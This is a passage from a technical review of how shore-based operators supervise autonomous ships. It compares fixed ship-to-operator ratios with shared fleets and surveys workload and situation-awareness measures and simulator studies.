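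At another shore centre, a backup operator temporarily monitors the rest of the fleet when an operator is occupied with a critical event on one vessel. Participants thought this arrangement could be fragile on a larger scale. They also worried about a "carryover effect", in which an operator assumes that what is true of one ship is true of another. An operator who has just checked a fully charged ferry might assume that the next one also has enough battery for the crossing. One centre had up to 13 screens at a single workstation, with systems that worked in different ways, which makes such a mistake easier.

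Engineers told Man and Persson that they use abnormal sounds and smells to detect faults before an alarm goes off. Massterly's technician in Horten can't smell burning insulation on a ship, but the people still aboard can. Removing those people may therefore be a bigger change than adding a fourth ship, and a company that did both at once would struggle to tell which change caused a problem.

Gradual change also has risks. One operator planned to leave authority with the captain at first and expand the shore centre's responsibilities in phases, but the rules for transferring control during those phases were largely undefined. Some navigators wanted people on board to keep authority over manoeuvres in the near term, while a fleet engineer ashore thought the centre should be in charge from the start. In an emergency, such a disagreement could lead both sides to hesitate or give conflicting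 orders.

Companies also face commercial pressure to hurry. One company that runs a shore centre estimated that crew accounts for 50–60% of operating costs on short routes. Its business model depended on reducing that cost, which it could not do while regulators required people on board. Man and Persson's study is exploratory, and many of the participants were describing systems that do not exist yet, so their concerns are more useful as a list of things to test at each step than as evidence that a particular ratio is unsafe.

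### Failures that small steps may miss

A company could add ships one at a time for years and never see two of them need help at once. If independent requests come as rarely as MUNIN assumed and each takes an hour, two ships sailing continuously would have overlapping requests about once in 57 years, three ships once in 19 years, and six ships once in just under four years. A company that spent a full year at each step from two ships to five would have about a 70% chance of reaching six without seeing an overlap. In that case its record would look excellent, but its operators would have had no practice at handling overlapping requests, the task most likely to overwhelm them.

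Supporters of small steps reasonably reply that a company doesn't need to wait for requests to overlap. It can measure how often single requests occur and how long they take, then calculate how often they will overlap. It can also stage a second fault during a drill, as MUNIN's researchers did in the simulator, using faults and response times taken from real ships. While crews are still aboard, an operator who fails the drill puts nobody in danger.

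The reply is weaker for failures with a common cause. A storm or a network fault can affect every ship at the same time, so a calculation that treats requests as independent will underestimate the risk. Man and Persson saw a connection fail during one of their visits to a shore centre. Crews can also hide problems from people ashore, for example by fixing a pump before the technician notices the alarm. The company should count each of these fixes as a request for help, and it would be safest to go back to one ship per operator when the crew leaves. If drills show that one person cannot deal with two ships at once, the company needs a second operator who is free to take one.

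## The case for sharing a fleet among several operators

A fixed ratio of ships to operators has to suit both a quiet night in mid-ocean and a foggy morning in a busy strait. A ratio low enough for the strait leaves operators with little to do while their ships are on the ocean, and the owner pays for that idle time. A higher ratio saves money on the ocean but gives an operator too much to do when their ships reach the strait together. Several operators could instead share the whole fleet, so that each ship goes to whoever has capacity at the time.

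### Why a single number fits badly

Van den Broek (2019) argues in *JIP Autonomous Shipping*, a report for TNO, that an autonomous ship's performance depends on its automation, the complexity of the waters and support from people ashore. The automation changes little from hour to hour unless something breaks, but the waters change as the ship moves. A ship that needs five minutes of checking an hour on the ocean may need almost constant attention among ferries and fishing boats. For this reason, MUNIN's designers intended six ships per operator only for the open ocean. Fog increases the attention needed by every ship in an area, while a failed radar affects only one ship. Van den Broek describes *Yara Birkeland*'s planned routes as 7 and 30 nautical miles long, with little traffic. A ratio that worked there would be a poor guide to how many ships one operator could supervise in the Dover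 Strait.

Sharing a fleet replaces a ratio for each operator with a ratio for the whole centre, and the number of ships per person can then vary from hour to hour. An owner still has to decide how many people to put on each watch, so some researchers go a little too far when they conclude that the ratio is the wrong thing to study. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), for example, quotes a comment by John Senders on the same debate about drones. If the whole team is a flexible system, he wrote, "the very question of the UAV:Operator ratio itself becomes irrelevant".

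### TNO's many-to-many concept

The TNO researchers call their arrangement many-to-many because many operators supervise many ships and no ship is permanently assigned to one person. Their paper, *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers*, proposes three functions to make this workable.

Dynamic task allocation sets who looks after what and changes the assignments as demand changes. Continuous risk assessment covers ships that an operator has not looked at recently. When the risk to an operation rises, the system prompts the operator to rebuild awareness of it. For example, if fog is forming in a strait two hours ahead of a ship, a prompt then gives the operator far more time than an alarm at the entrance. With progressive disclosure, the display starts with a summary and reveals more detail as the operator needs it. The researchers consider conventional control displays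 less suitable because nobody can supervise all the ships in parallel.

The concept assumes automation so mature that ships no longer need permanent supervision and a person may have to intervene only in extreme and very rare situations. This weakens the case for sharing ships to balance the work, since there would usually be little work to balance. Sharing seems more valuable at an intermediate stage, when ships can manage alone on the ocean but still need a lot of help near land. Even with mature automation, an operator handling one of those rare emergencies would still need colleagues to take over the other ships.

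TNO developed the concept for container cranes as well as ships, as part of MOSES, a European Union project on short-sea shipping. TNO's *Autonomous detection and moving of containers optimises the European Short Sea Supply* (2023) describes a shore centre where several operators handle several loading and unloading operations at once. The crane detects people, cars and other objects, and can make an emergency stop and notify an operator. It also produces a three-dimensional model of its surroundings, which helps the operator understand what is happening. But a crane is easier to share than a ship because it can usually stop and wait while an operator catches up, whereas a ship that stops in a strait may drift into danger.

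### How the allocation algorithm works

Brug, Van Der Waa and colleagues (2022) present a method for allocating supervision among operators in *Dynamic Task Allocation Algorithms within Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control*. Its inputs are the operations that need supervision, the operators suited to them and the workload each operator can bear. For instance, a port approach might go only to a qualified navigator, and a tired operator might have a lower workload limit than a fresh one.

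The allocator also needs an estimate of how demanding each task is. TNO has a method for this, the cognitive task load model, which Mark Neerincx developed. It uses three measures:

- *Time occupied* is the share of the available time that the tasks take up. Under MUNIN's schedule, active checks on six ships take up half of each hour.
- *Level of information processing* describes how much thought the tasks require. Acknowledging a routine message takes little, applying a collision rule takes more, and diagnosing an unfamiliar engine fault takes the most.
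- *Task-set switches* are the moves from one group of tasks to another. An operator who checks six ships in turn makes at least six switches an hour, and each switch takes effort.

Operators risk overload when they score high on all three measures and underload when they score low on all three. Under this model, someone who spends 30 minutes an hour acknowledging routine messages from one ship has a much lighter load than someone who spends the same amount of time diagnosing faults on four ships.

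Neerincx's method began as a way to design jobs. *Assessing cognitive load distributions for envisioned task allocations and support functions* applies it to the bridge of a Dutch navy ship. The bridge crew would both navigate and supervise the ship's machinery, so the separate control room could be left empty in non-critical situations. In lecture slides, TNO (2009) also proposed using the model in real time to adapt the support operators receive. An allocator needs this real-time version, plus a limit for each measure or a rule that combines the measures into one score.

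Suppose that the three measures do give a single load, $w_j$, for each ship $j$, and that operator $i$ has a capacity of $C_i$. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if operator $i$ has ship $j$ and 0 otherwise. In this simplified version, every ship has exactly one operator, and nobody may exceed his or her capacity:

$$\sum_j w_j x_{ij} \le C_i.$$

Among the allocations that meet this condition, the fairest is the one that keeps the busiest operator's share of capacity as low as possible:

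$$\min_x \; \max_i \; \frac{\sum_j w_j x_{ij}}{C_i}.$$

Trying every possible allocation is slow because three operators can divide 18 ships in $3^{18}$ ways, or about 387 million. Brug and colleagues instead use iterative deepening depth-first search, which explores a tree of possible decisions to a depth of one step, then two steps, and so on. If each step moves one ship from one operator to another, there are only 36 ways to move one ship and 612 ways to move two. Because the search tries these first, it also finds an acceptable allocation with as few handovers as possible.

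The method lists which operator supervises which operations, and the centre can rerun the calculation when something changes. Brug and colleagues report that in simulated experiments it distributed complex operations effectively and with reasonable computing effort. They mention no trial with people in their summary. The simulations support the claim that the algorithm can divide a given set of loads, but they can't show that the loads match what operators experience, or that an operator who receives a new ship at 3 a.m. will be ready for it.

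### A watch with three kinds of water

The number of ships per operator could vary during a watch. In an illustrative example with invented weights, a ship counts as 1 point in open sea, 2 in a strait and 4 on the approach to a port, and each operator has a limit of 6 points. One person could therefore supervise six ships in open sea or three in a strait, but a ship approaching port would leave room for only two others in open sea.

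Operators A and B start an eight-hour watch with four ships each. Two of A's ships pass through a strait, while all of B's stay in open sea throughout.

| Time | What happens | A's ships | A's load | B's load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The watch begins | 4 open sea | 4 | 4 |
| 10:00 | One of A's ships enters the strait | 3 open sea, 1 strait | 5 | 4 |
| 12:00 | Another of A's ships enters the strait | 2 open sea, 2 strait | 6 | 4 |
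| 14:00, without a transfer | The leading ship begins its port approach | 2 open sea, 1 strait, 1 port approach | 8 | 4 |
| 14:00, with a transfer | B has taken A's two open-sea ships | 1 strait, 1 port approach | 6 | 6 |

By 14:00, A is 2 points over the limit and could hand B either the ship in the strait or the two in open sea. Handing over the strait ship takes only one handover, but B would have to learn the traffic around it in a hurry. Handing over the two in open sea is probably better, because they need shorter briefings and A already knows the traffic around the other two. B ends up with six ships and A with two, although the centre still has four ships per operator. With a fixed ratio of four, A would stay over the limit while B had capacity to spare. A fixed ratio would have to be two ships each to protect A, which would require four operators instead of two.

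If each handover takes 15 minutes (also an invented figure), A needs to start by 13:30 to finish both by 14:00. At 12 knots, the leading ship is then still six nautical miles from the start of its approach. An allocator that always balanced the loads would move one ship at noon and the other at 14:00. That takes the same number of handovers but avoids doing both just before the most demanding part of the watch.

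Sharing cannot prevent overload when the total load exceeds the operators' combined capacity. If one of B's ships enters the strait at 15:00, the total load rises to 13 points, but the two operators can handle only 12 between them. The centre then needs a third operator, or it has to slow a ship down so that it reaches the strait later. Sharing therefore works best when ships reach difficult waters at different times, which a company can partly arrange through its sailing schedule.

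Voyage plans show most of these changes hours ahead, but not a breakdown or a sudden fog bank. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) lists three triggers for shifting work between people and machines that could also prompt a transfer: critical events, a drop in performance below a threshold, and physiological signs of strain. Critical events seem the most useful for ships, because an operator who has started acknowledging flags late may already be too busy to brief anyone. A drop in performance could still show that the weights are wrong.

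The weights would need a lot of checking. Adding up points assumes that two ships in a strait are twice as hard to supervise as one, but two simultaneous close encounters could be much harder than that. Two ships in the same traffic could also be less than twice as hard, since one radio call or weather report may serve both. A robotics paper, *Adaptive Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams for Independent and Homogeneous Tasks* (2020), proposes a method that relies less on fixed weights. The method reallocates work according to the measured condition and performance of each person and robot, and a separate module smooths the transition.

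### Teams and single operators with drones

Porat and colleagues made the same change of direction as TNO after several experiments with experienced military operators. They first asked how many drones one person could handle. With simple warning indicators, five operators who only had to monitor the health of the aircraft could supervise about 15 each. The operators reported high workload and a feeling of losing control after the 17th was added. A graph of each reading over time helped them find the source of a fault in under five minutes in 95% of cases, compared with an average of 13 minutes before. But they then spent more time on diagnosis and could supervise only ten aircraft. A better diagnostic display in a ROC could likewise encourage operators to investigate problems more thoroughly, leaving less time for the other ships.

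Operators who also had to direct the cameras and carry out a mission managed far fewer drones. Ten operators tried to use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Only three operators completed the four-minute scenarios with some success, and the other seven gave up.

The researchers then compared single operators with teams that controlled the same number of drones. The task was to watch a building, report vehicles that entered or left, and track suspicious ones. Six operators took part in the trials with two drones and eight in the trials with three. Some of the single operators, but none of the teams, had a toolkit that could, for example, move a camera automatically through a list of points or make one drone follow another.

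| Result | 2 drones, 1 operator | 2 drones, 1 operator with toolkit | 2 drones, team of 2 | 3 drones, 1 operator with toolkit | 3 drones, team of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed exits | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Missed entrances | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Missed suspicious vehicles | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Same vehicle reported more than once | 5% | 5% | 15% | 8% | 25% |
| Time for the mission to stabilise | 6 min | 2 min | 10 min | 3.5 min | 13 min |

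With two drones, a second person brought almost no benefit. The team missed about as many vehicles as the single operator, took longer to settle down and found the work so calm that it was boring. With three drones, the team missed fewer vehicles, but a quarter of its reports were duplicates and it needed 13 minutes to stabilise. Porat and colleagues also tried four drones with five operators, but found the results hard to analyse. Single operators felt lost, and some of them ignored the fourth drone. The team of four talked constantly and sent many duplicate reports.

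These results give only limited support to sharing a fleet. Each team had one operator per drone, so the team of three used three times the labour of the single operator it outperformed. A fair test would compare equal numbers of people, such as three operators who each have six ships and three who share all 18. The difference in tools also makes the comparison less clear, although it should have favoured the single operators.

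The study is more useful for deciding how to divide the work. Porat and colleagues concluded that one operator does better when the areas of interest overlap, because a team must spend time coordinating, and that a team does better when the areas are unconnected. They describe no condition in which only the overlap changed, so this conclusion is partly an interpretation. If it holds for ships, an allocator should assign two ships in the same strait to one operator, provided that operator can manage both, and divide ships that are far apart between operators. The balancing rule above does not account for this because it is based only on each operator's load.

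Another experiment suggests that operators could divide the work by type of task. Three operators each drove a slow ground vehicle along a border fence while watching for hazards, and missed 5% of the hazards on the fence. When the same three watched the cameras of five vehicles but did not drive, they missed 3%. This was close to the 2% missed by pairs in which one person drove a single vehicle and the other watched. A ROC could likewise have one person handle engine faults for the whole fleet while another handles traffic. Massterly's chief engineer already works roughly this way.

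They recommend a compromise between a fixed ratio and complete flexibility. Each operator would normally control two drones, take a third on demand, and supervise up to six if the areas are related. A ROC could adopt the same pattern with different numbers. Operators would then know most of their ships well and only occasionally have to take on another.

### What sharing costs

Every transfer takes time from two people. In the example above, two handovers of 15 minutes would use one hour of the 16 hours that A and B work between them, or about 6%. That is a small share of their time to spend on avoiding an overload, but an allocator that moved ships whenever the loads differed slightly could use up the capacity it was meant to free. A company can prevent this by setting a minimum time between transfers and ignoring small imbalances. Besides the briefing, each operator also has to make the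 effort of switching attention to a new ship.

Unfamiliarity is harder to eliminate, because an operator who receives a ship with a fault has not seen the fault develop. *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* warns that even after someone detects a problem, understanding it and deciding what to do can take considerable time. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a survey about conventional merchant ships in which people needed minutes to respond and recover their awareness, including the time to reach the controls. The survey also put the time available in hazardous situations at several minutes, so a transfer during an emergency could use up most of it.

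The best reply is to pass on the quiet ships and leave the difficult one with the operator who knows it, as A does in the example. This doesn't work if that operator lacks the skill for the problem or has two difficult ships at once. Better displays could help in those cases. Besides his special alarm screen, Porathe suggests running a copy of the ship's automation in the control centre, so that an operator can follow what the ship is doing during short losses of communication. A new operator could perhaps use the same copy to see the ship's next planned action. Operators under fixed ratios also face unfamiliar ships, because the next operator has to learn the whole group at every change of watch.

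Unclear responsibility could be the most dangerous drawback of sharing a fleet. The duplicate reports in the drone study were mostly a nuisance, but if each operator assumes a colleague is dealing with a problem, the result could be a collision. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) gives the example of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald*, which collided with the container ship *ACX Crystal* in 2017. *Fitzgerald* had two teams on watch, one on the bridge and one in the combat information centre, but they communicated poorly and the ship failed to give way as it should have.

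A centre can reduce this risk by always having one named operator responsible for each ship. The old operator would stay responsible until the new one explicitly accepted the ship, and both operators' screens would show the change. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) raises further questions about sharing uncrewed vehicles, including how operators should communicate and which of them should work together. Two operators who have trained together may be able to transfer a ship in a few words that would confuse operators who have not.

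Josten, who reviewed 51 publications, counts an exchange as evidence of shared thinking only if the recipient takes up the information and it changes the team's understanding or plan. By that standard, an operator who says "understood" but keeps following the old route has not received the handover. Josten also finds that researchers measure team cognition in fragmented ways, which makes it hard to compare shared centres.

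Sharing also adds costs. Van den Broek notes that estimates of savings from autonomous ships often leave out shore staff, operator training, support systems and communications. Sharing requires more of all of these except perhaps staff. For a company with three ships on short fixed routes, an allocation algorithm would probably cost more than it saved, and a supervisor could make the same decisions by looking at the voyage plans. The case for sharing is much stronger for a centre with dozens of ships in different waters.

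### What would settle the disagreement

The choice between a fixed number of ships per operator, gradual increases and a shared fleet depends largely on facts that researchers can measure. If ships in open water need help only once every 1,000 hours, and one operator can deal with two problems at once, six ships per operator may be adequate and sharing would add handovers for little benefit. If ships need help much more often, or performance drops suddenly at some number of ships, it is safer to add them one at a time, provided that drills can reveal the drop before it causes an accident. Sharing works better if ships need attention at different times and handing one over takes less effort than it saves. The most direct test would give the same operators the same ships twice, once in fixed groups and once as a shared fleet, and compare missed events, response times and workload. It is also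 still unclear whether one person can supervise several ships, since *Foundation models on the bridge* found no published demonstration of anyone doing so robustly in realistic conditions.

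## How workload and awareness are measured

To compare three ships per operator with six, researchers need to detect when the operator has too much to do or has lost track of a ship. They can ask the operator, time the work, test what the operator knows, or record physiological signals. These methods often give different results, so a ratio of ships to operators may look safe on one measure and unsafe on another.

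### Rating workload with NASA-TLX

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates it, usually from 0 to 100, on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so on every scale a higher rating means more workload.

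The raw score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted score, the operator also looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it, from 0 to 5. If $r_k$ is the rating on scale $k$ and $n_k$ is its weight,

$$\text{raw} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_k r_k, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_k n_k r_k.$$

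An operator who has just finished a difficult watch with six ships might give these ratings:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 920 |

The raw score is 50 and the weighted score is 61. Much of the difference comes from physical demand, which lowers the raw score even though it hardly matters to someone at a desk. Comparing a raw score from one study with a weighted score from another could therefore be misleading. Neither score is a percentage of the operator's capacity, so a score of 50 doesn't mean the operator could take on twice as many ships.

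Yoshida, Shimizu and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of the Relationship between Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships and the Operator's Mental Workload*, used NASA-TLX to compare work on a ship's bridge with work in a ROC. They interviewed ten serving officers, from third officers to captains, and used recorded video to show them the conditions. The officers rated 25 scenarios that varied the automation, the position of the crew, the waters and the video link. These are the average scores for coastal waters in clear weather:

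| Position of the responsible officer and lookout | No autonomy | Navigation support | Autonomous navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the bridge | 33 | 30 | 39 |
| Officer ashore, lookout on the bridge | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Both ashore | 67 | 60 | 57 |
| Officer ashore, no lookout | 73 | 67 | 60 |

Automation reduced workload ashore but not on the bridge. The waters affected workload more than automation did. With autonomous navigation and both people ashore, the workload score rose from 54 on the open ocean to 84 in a foggy channel with five ships approaching at once. Replacing rough video with a still image every ten seconds raised the coastal score from 57 to 74.

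Every scenario had only one ship, so the study can't show how many an officer could supervise. The score of 84 suggests an officer would have little capacity left for a second ship in the foggy channel. But the officers had no experience with autonomous ships and had to imagine the work they were rating. This may be why they gave 54 to an ocean watch with one passing ship every four hours, but only 33 to navigating an ordinary ship along the coast.

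### Why averages hide peaks

An operator who fills in NASA-TLX at the end of a watch gives one workload score for the whole watch. Instantaneous Self-Assessment, a method from air traffic control, provides more detail because the operator rates their current workload from 1 to 5 every few minutes.

Suppose an operator gives a rating every ten minutes for eight hours. Two ships need help at the same time for 20 minutes, so two ratings are 5 and the other 46 are 2. The average is 2.1, which suggests an easy watch. More quiet hours would lower the average without making those 20 minutes any safer. A ROC should therefore look at the highest ratings and how long they last. Smieszek, Joeres and Russwinkel (2015) make a similar argument about proposals to give one air traffic controller two small airports, saying it is important to identify the periods when overload is likely.

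Each prompt for a momentary rating interrupts the operator, who may ignore it when busiest. Researchers who leave unanswered prompts out of their analysis could then overlook the peaks in workload they were trying to measure. It is safer to treat an unanswered prompt as a possible sign of overload.

### Timing the work

Utilisation is the share of a watch during which the operator is occupied with tasks. Researchers can calculate it from computer logs or video without relying on the operator's opinion, but they have to decide what counts as a task. Under MUNIN's schedule for six ships, utilisation is 50% if only the active checks count, and 100% if passive monitoring counts too.

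Utilisation also can't exceed 100%, so it doesn't show how much work is waiting. If two ships each need 15 minutes of work within the same 20 minutes, the log records 100% utilisation but not the 10 minutes of work left over.

Researchers can measure spare capacity with a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The operator is supposed to put the ships first, so slow or missed responses suggest that the ships leave little attention for anything else. In a ROC, routine radio calls could be a more realistic secondary task. But a secondary task adds to the workload, and an operator who gives it too much attention may neglect the ships.

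### Testing what the operator knows

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests awareness by freezing a simulation without warning. The researcher blanks the screens and asks, for example, which ship has a contact on its port bow, whether that contact has to give way, and how close it will pass. The score is the percentage of answers that match the simulator's records. With six ships, the researcher needs to score each ship separately, because an operator could get 83% overall by knowing everything about five ships and nothing about the sixth.

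SAGAT relies fairly heavily on memory. An operator who can't recall a ship's speed but could find it in two seconds still gets the answer wrong. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids this problem by leaving the screens on and the simulation running. The operator accepts a question when ready and then answers it. A long delay before accepting suggests a high workload, while a slow answer suggests that the operator neither knew the information nor knew where to find it. A supervisor could ask such questions by telephone during a real watch. The main problem with SPAM is that a question about traffic near a particular ship prompts the operator to look there, which may reveal a contact the operator would otherwise have missed.

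With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own awareness. The usual version has ten items in three groups: the demand that the situation makes on attention ($D$), the supply of attention available ($S$), and the operator's understanding ($U$). Adding up the ratings in each group gives

$$SA = U + S - D.$$

The ten dimensions that participants rated in MUNIN's pressure test appear to come from this scale. The scale is quick to complete and doesn't interrupt the task, but its formula subtracts demand, so a harder task lowers the score even if the operator knows just as much.

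In an October 2026 preprint, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues asked 18 students and researchers to monitor one simulated vehicle at a time. It was either a ground vehicle with eight others around it or a drone with 14 others at three heights. After about ten seconds, up to three of the others converged on it. Participants had screens, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each hazard, or both. After each trial, they reported what they had noticed and completed the SART and NASA-TLX questionnaires.

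With screens alone, the average SART score was 21.3 for the ground vehicle and 16.0 for the drone. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower awareness with the drone to higher demand and reduced understanding. Based on their averages for each group of items, higher demand lowered the score by 5.6 points and lower understanding by 2.1, while a greater supply of attention raised it by 2.4. The effect of demand alone was slightly larger than the 5.3-point difference between the vehicles, so much of the apparent loss of awareness is a rise in workload. Ratings of demand were also correlated with NASA-TLX workload in all six conditions, with coefficients between 0.55 and 0.90. Anyone who uses SART to compare ratios of ships to operators should report understanding separately.

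### Feeling aware and being aware

With the drone, participants rated their awareness higher when they had the vest and blank screens than when they had only the screens, with average SART scores of 21.5 and 16.0. They may have known more, since the vest indicated the directions they had to report, or they may just have found the task easier or felt more confident. Wang and colleagues had participants report the number, positions and order of the hazards, but they give no accuracy results, which could have helped to show which explanation is right.

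They do cite a 1998 comparison by Endsley and others, in which SAGAT measured how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART was more closely associated with their confidence and opinion of their own performance. This fits the criticism Man noted, that people with poor awareness may not know it is poor. A high SART score is therefore weak evidence that an operator can safely supervise six ships, although a low one is still worth taking seriously.

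Wang and colleagues also conclude that the vest improved awareness without increasing workload. Workload did not differ significantly between the three displays, but the comparison had a statistical power of only 0.39, so it could easily have missed a modest increase.

### Signals from the eyes, heart and brain

Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, and many also measure blinks and pupil size. For an operator supervising several ships, the most useful measure may be the time since they last looked at each one. An operator who hasn't looked at one ship for 40 minutes can't have an up-to-date picture of it. But an operator can also look at a contact without noticing that it is on a collision course.

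Eye movements can also help estimate workload. *Mental Workload (MWL) Measurement of Officers in Simulated Ship Navigation* (2022) found that officers' workload rose and their performance fell as task load increased. A neural network predicted workload from their eye responses with 79.2% accuracy, which is promising for research but too low for an overload alarm. If operators were overloaded 2% of the time, and the network were equally accurate whether or not they were overloaded, about 93% of its warnings would be false.

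Other sensors measure the body's response to work. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heartbeat, which tends to become faster and more regular under stress. Skin sensors detect changes in sweating. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to measure oxygen in the blood near the surface of the brain.

Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025), in *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, used all four measures at once. They chose Tetris as a substitute for work such as operating a ship because it combines time pressure with planning and needs little training. Their 30 participants, mostly students, played three four-minute versions: one easy throughout, one hard throughout, and one that grew steadily harder. Participants also had to switch off five alarms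 in each version. The hard version did prove harder than the easy one. A new game began after each loss, and players averaged 6.5 games in the hard version, compared with 1.7 in the easy version.

| Measure | Hard compared with easy | As the game grew harder |
|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (1 to 7) | Higher (4.5 against 3.4) | Only one rating, after the game (4.6) |
| fNIRS | Mixed | Brain activity mostly fell |
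| EEG | Stronger signals at a few electrodes | No significant change |
| ECG | No significant difference | Two measures suggested more stress |
| Skin response | No significant difference | Not analysed by stage |
| Time to switch off alarms | No significant difference | No significant change |

The fNIRS results are the most worrying for automatic monitoring of operators. Brain activity was highest early in the game that grew harder and fell as the difficulty increased, perhaps because players tired or gave up. If the same happens in a ROC, a low reading could mean that an operator has nothing to do or is overwhelmed. To tell the two apart, a monitoring system would need data on how many flags were waiting.

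The weak results for heart and skin may be partly due to the experiment. Dybvik and colleagues offered a gift certificate for the best performance, which could have kept everyone alert even in the easy version. They think the alarms added stress too, and would leave out both the prize and the alarms if they ran the experiment again. They also lost the ratings of mental demand through an error. The signals could also behave differently in real supervision, which involves hours of watching autonomous ships rather than four minutes of constant action in Tetris.

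### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "workload". According to the National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, researchers have used it for the demands of the task, the effort a person makes to meet them, and the person's performance. These don't always rise and fall together. When a second ship raises a red flag, demand rises, and the operator may work harder and still deal with both ships in time, so performance doesn't change. If a third flag makes the operator give up on one ship, demand rises again while effort and performance fall.

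A trial needs at least one measure of performance and one of effort. Two operators may both deal with every alert in time, but if one rates the watch 30 on the NASA-TLX workload scale and the other rates it 80, the second probably has less capacity for another ship. An effort score is much harder to interpret without a record of missed contacts or late responses.

### Is 70% utilisation a safe limit?

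The most popular proposed threshold above which a ratio of ships to operators is clearly unsafe is 70% utilisation, meaning the operator is busy 70% of the time. Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, trace it to a 1978 study by Schmidt, who used simulated air traffic control and a queuing model. Average delays rose rapidly as controllers' utilisation increased from 65% to 75%. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that performance fell significantly when people redirecting cruise missiles were busy more than 70% of the time. A 2010 study of people controlling several drones produced a similar result.

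That is reasonable evidence that high utilisation causes trouble in jobs with a steady stream of short tasks. It is weaker evidence for a fixed limit, because delays in any queue grow quickly as the server gets busier. In the simplest model, with random arrivals and handling times, the average time from a request to its completion is

$$W = \frac{S}{1-u},$$

where $S$ is the average handling time and $u$ is utilisation. A request takes twice its handling time at 50% utilisation, 3.3 times at 70% and ten times at 90%. The curve steepens smoothly, with nothing special at 70%. CMG (2009), an association of computer performance specialists, quotes a similar 70% rule for computer systems, but its own calculation for this curve finds no bend there.

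The formula suggests that a safe limit depends on how long a ship can wait. If requests take six minutes to handle on average, the average time from request to completion is 20 minutes at 70% utilisation. If ships can wait only ten minutes, the limit falls to 40%, and if they can wait an hour, it rises to 90%. These figures are too generous, because in this model 37% of requests take longer than the average. A 70% limit could be lower than necessary for minor engine faults in mid-ocean but dangerously high for close encounters near a port.

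Lee and colleagues asked 28 people to set the speeds of simulated aircraft to avoid collisions, with short breaks between periods of work. They found no sudden change in the error rate at 70% utilisation. Their fitted line rose from about 28% errors at 33% utilisation to 36% at 90%. This result doesn't disprove the 70% limit, because everyone was busy about 90% of the time overall and the lower utilisation figures came only from the moments just after a break. They also note that 70% utilisation over 20 minutes could mean 14 minutes of work and a six-minute break, or two rounds of seven minutes' work and three minutes' rest. The pattern of breaks made no significant difference in their task, but no break lasted more than 30 seconds.

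Researchers have looked for other limits, with mixed success. *Experimental Investigation of the Bounded Rationality Constraint* (Louvet, Casey and Levis, 1987) reported that a threshold could be established for how much information people can process. But in a later dissertation, *Detection of operator performance breakdown in a multitask environment*, Yoo wrote that nobody had scientifically defined or demonstrated the point at which an operator's performance breaks down. *Workload Thresholds for Human Performance Models* (Steinberg, Donohoo and colleagues, 2017) warns that models used to set crew size lead to bad decisions if they lack effective thresholds.

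A limit on NASA-TLX would be even harder to defend. In the study by Yoshida and colleagues, officers with autonomous navigation gave the foggy channel a score of 70 when they and their lookout were on the bridge. A limit of 60 would therefore rule out supervising that ship from its own bridge, while a limit of 80 might allow a ratio that leaves ships unattended. It makes more sense to limit outcomes for the ships, such as the number of red flags left unanswered past their deadline, and to use workload scores to compare ratios within a single trial. If the same operators average 40 with three ships and 65 with four, the effect of adding the fourth ship needs a closer look even if nobody has missed a flag.

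## Experiments with one, three and six ships

Since MUNIN's trials, a few simulator experiments have compared operators who supervised different numbers of ships, usually one or three. Operators reported more work with more ships, and in the largest experiment they also performed worse. However, the samples were small and the sessions were much shorter than a real watch.

### One ship or three

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people, some of them navigators and the others gamers. Each person had to intervene twice. The first intervention was a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to the operator. The second was a takeover, in which the operator had to detect the event and then take control. The researchers varied five conditions:

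| Condition | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Background of the operator | Navigator | Gamer |
| Ships supervised | 1 | 3 |
| Passive monitoring before the event | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time available to act | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Decision support system | Available | Unavailable |

Operators performed worse with three ships than with one, and worse when they had less time or no decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. The longer monitoring period affected boredom but made little difference to performance.

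The deadlines of 20 seconds and one minute were very tight. An operator who took the minute that Rødseth and colleagues estimated would miss the shorter deadline and use up all of the longer one. A ship at 12 knots covers about 120 metres in 20 seconds and 370 metres in a minute. The experiment is therefore a good reason to be cautious about three ships per operator near a port, where a problem can become an accident within a minute. It is much weaker evidence about the open ocean, where an operator should have about ten minutes.

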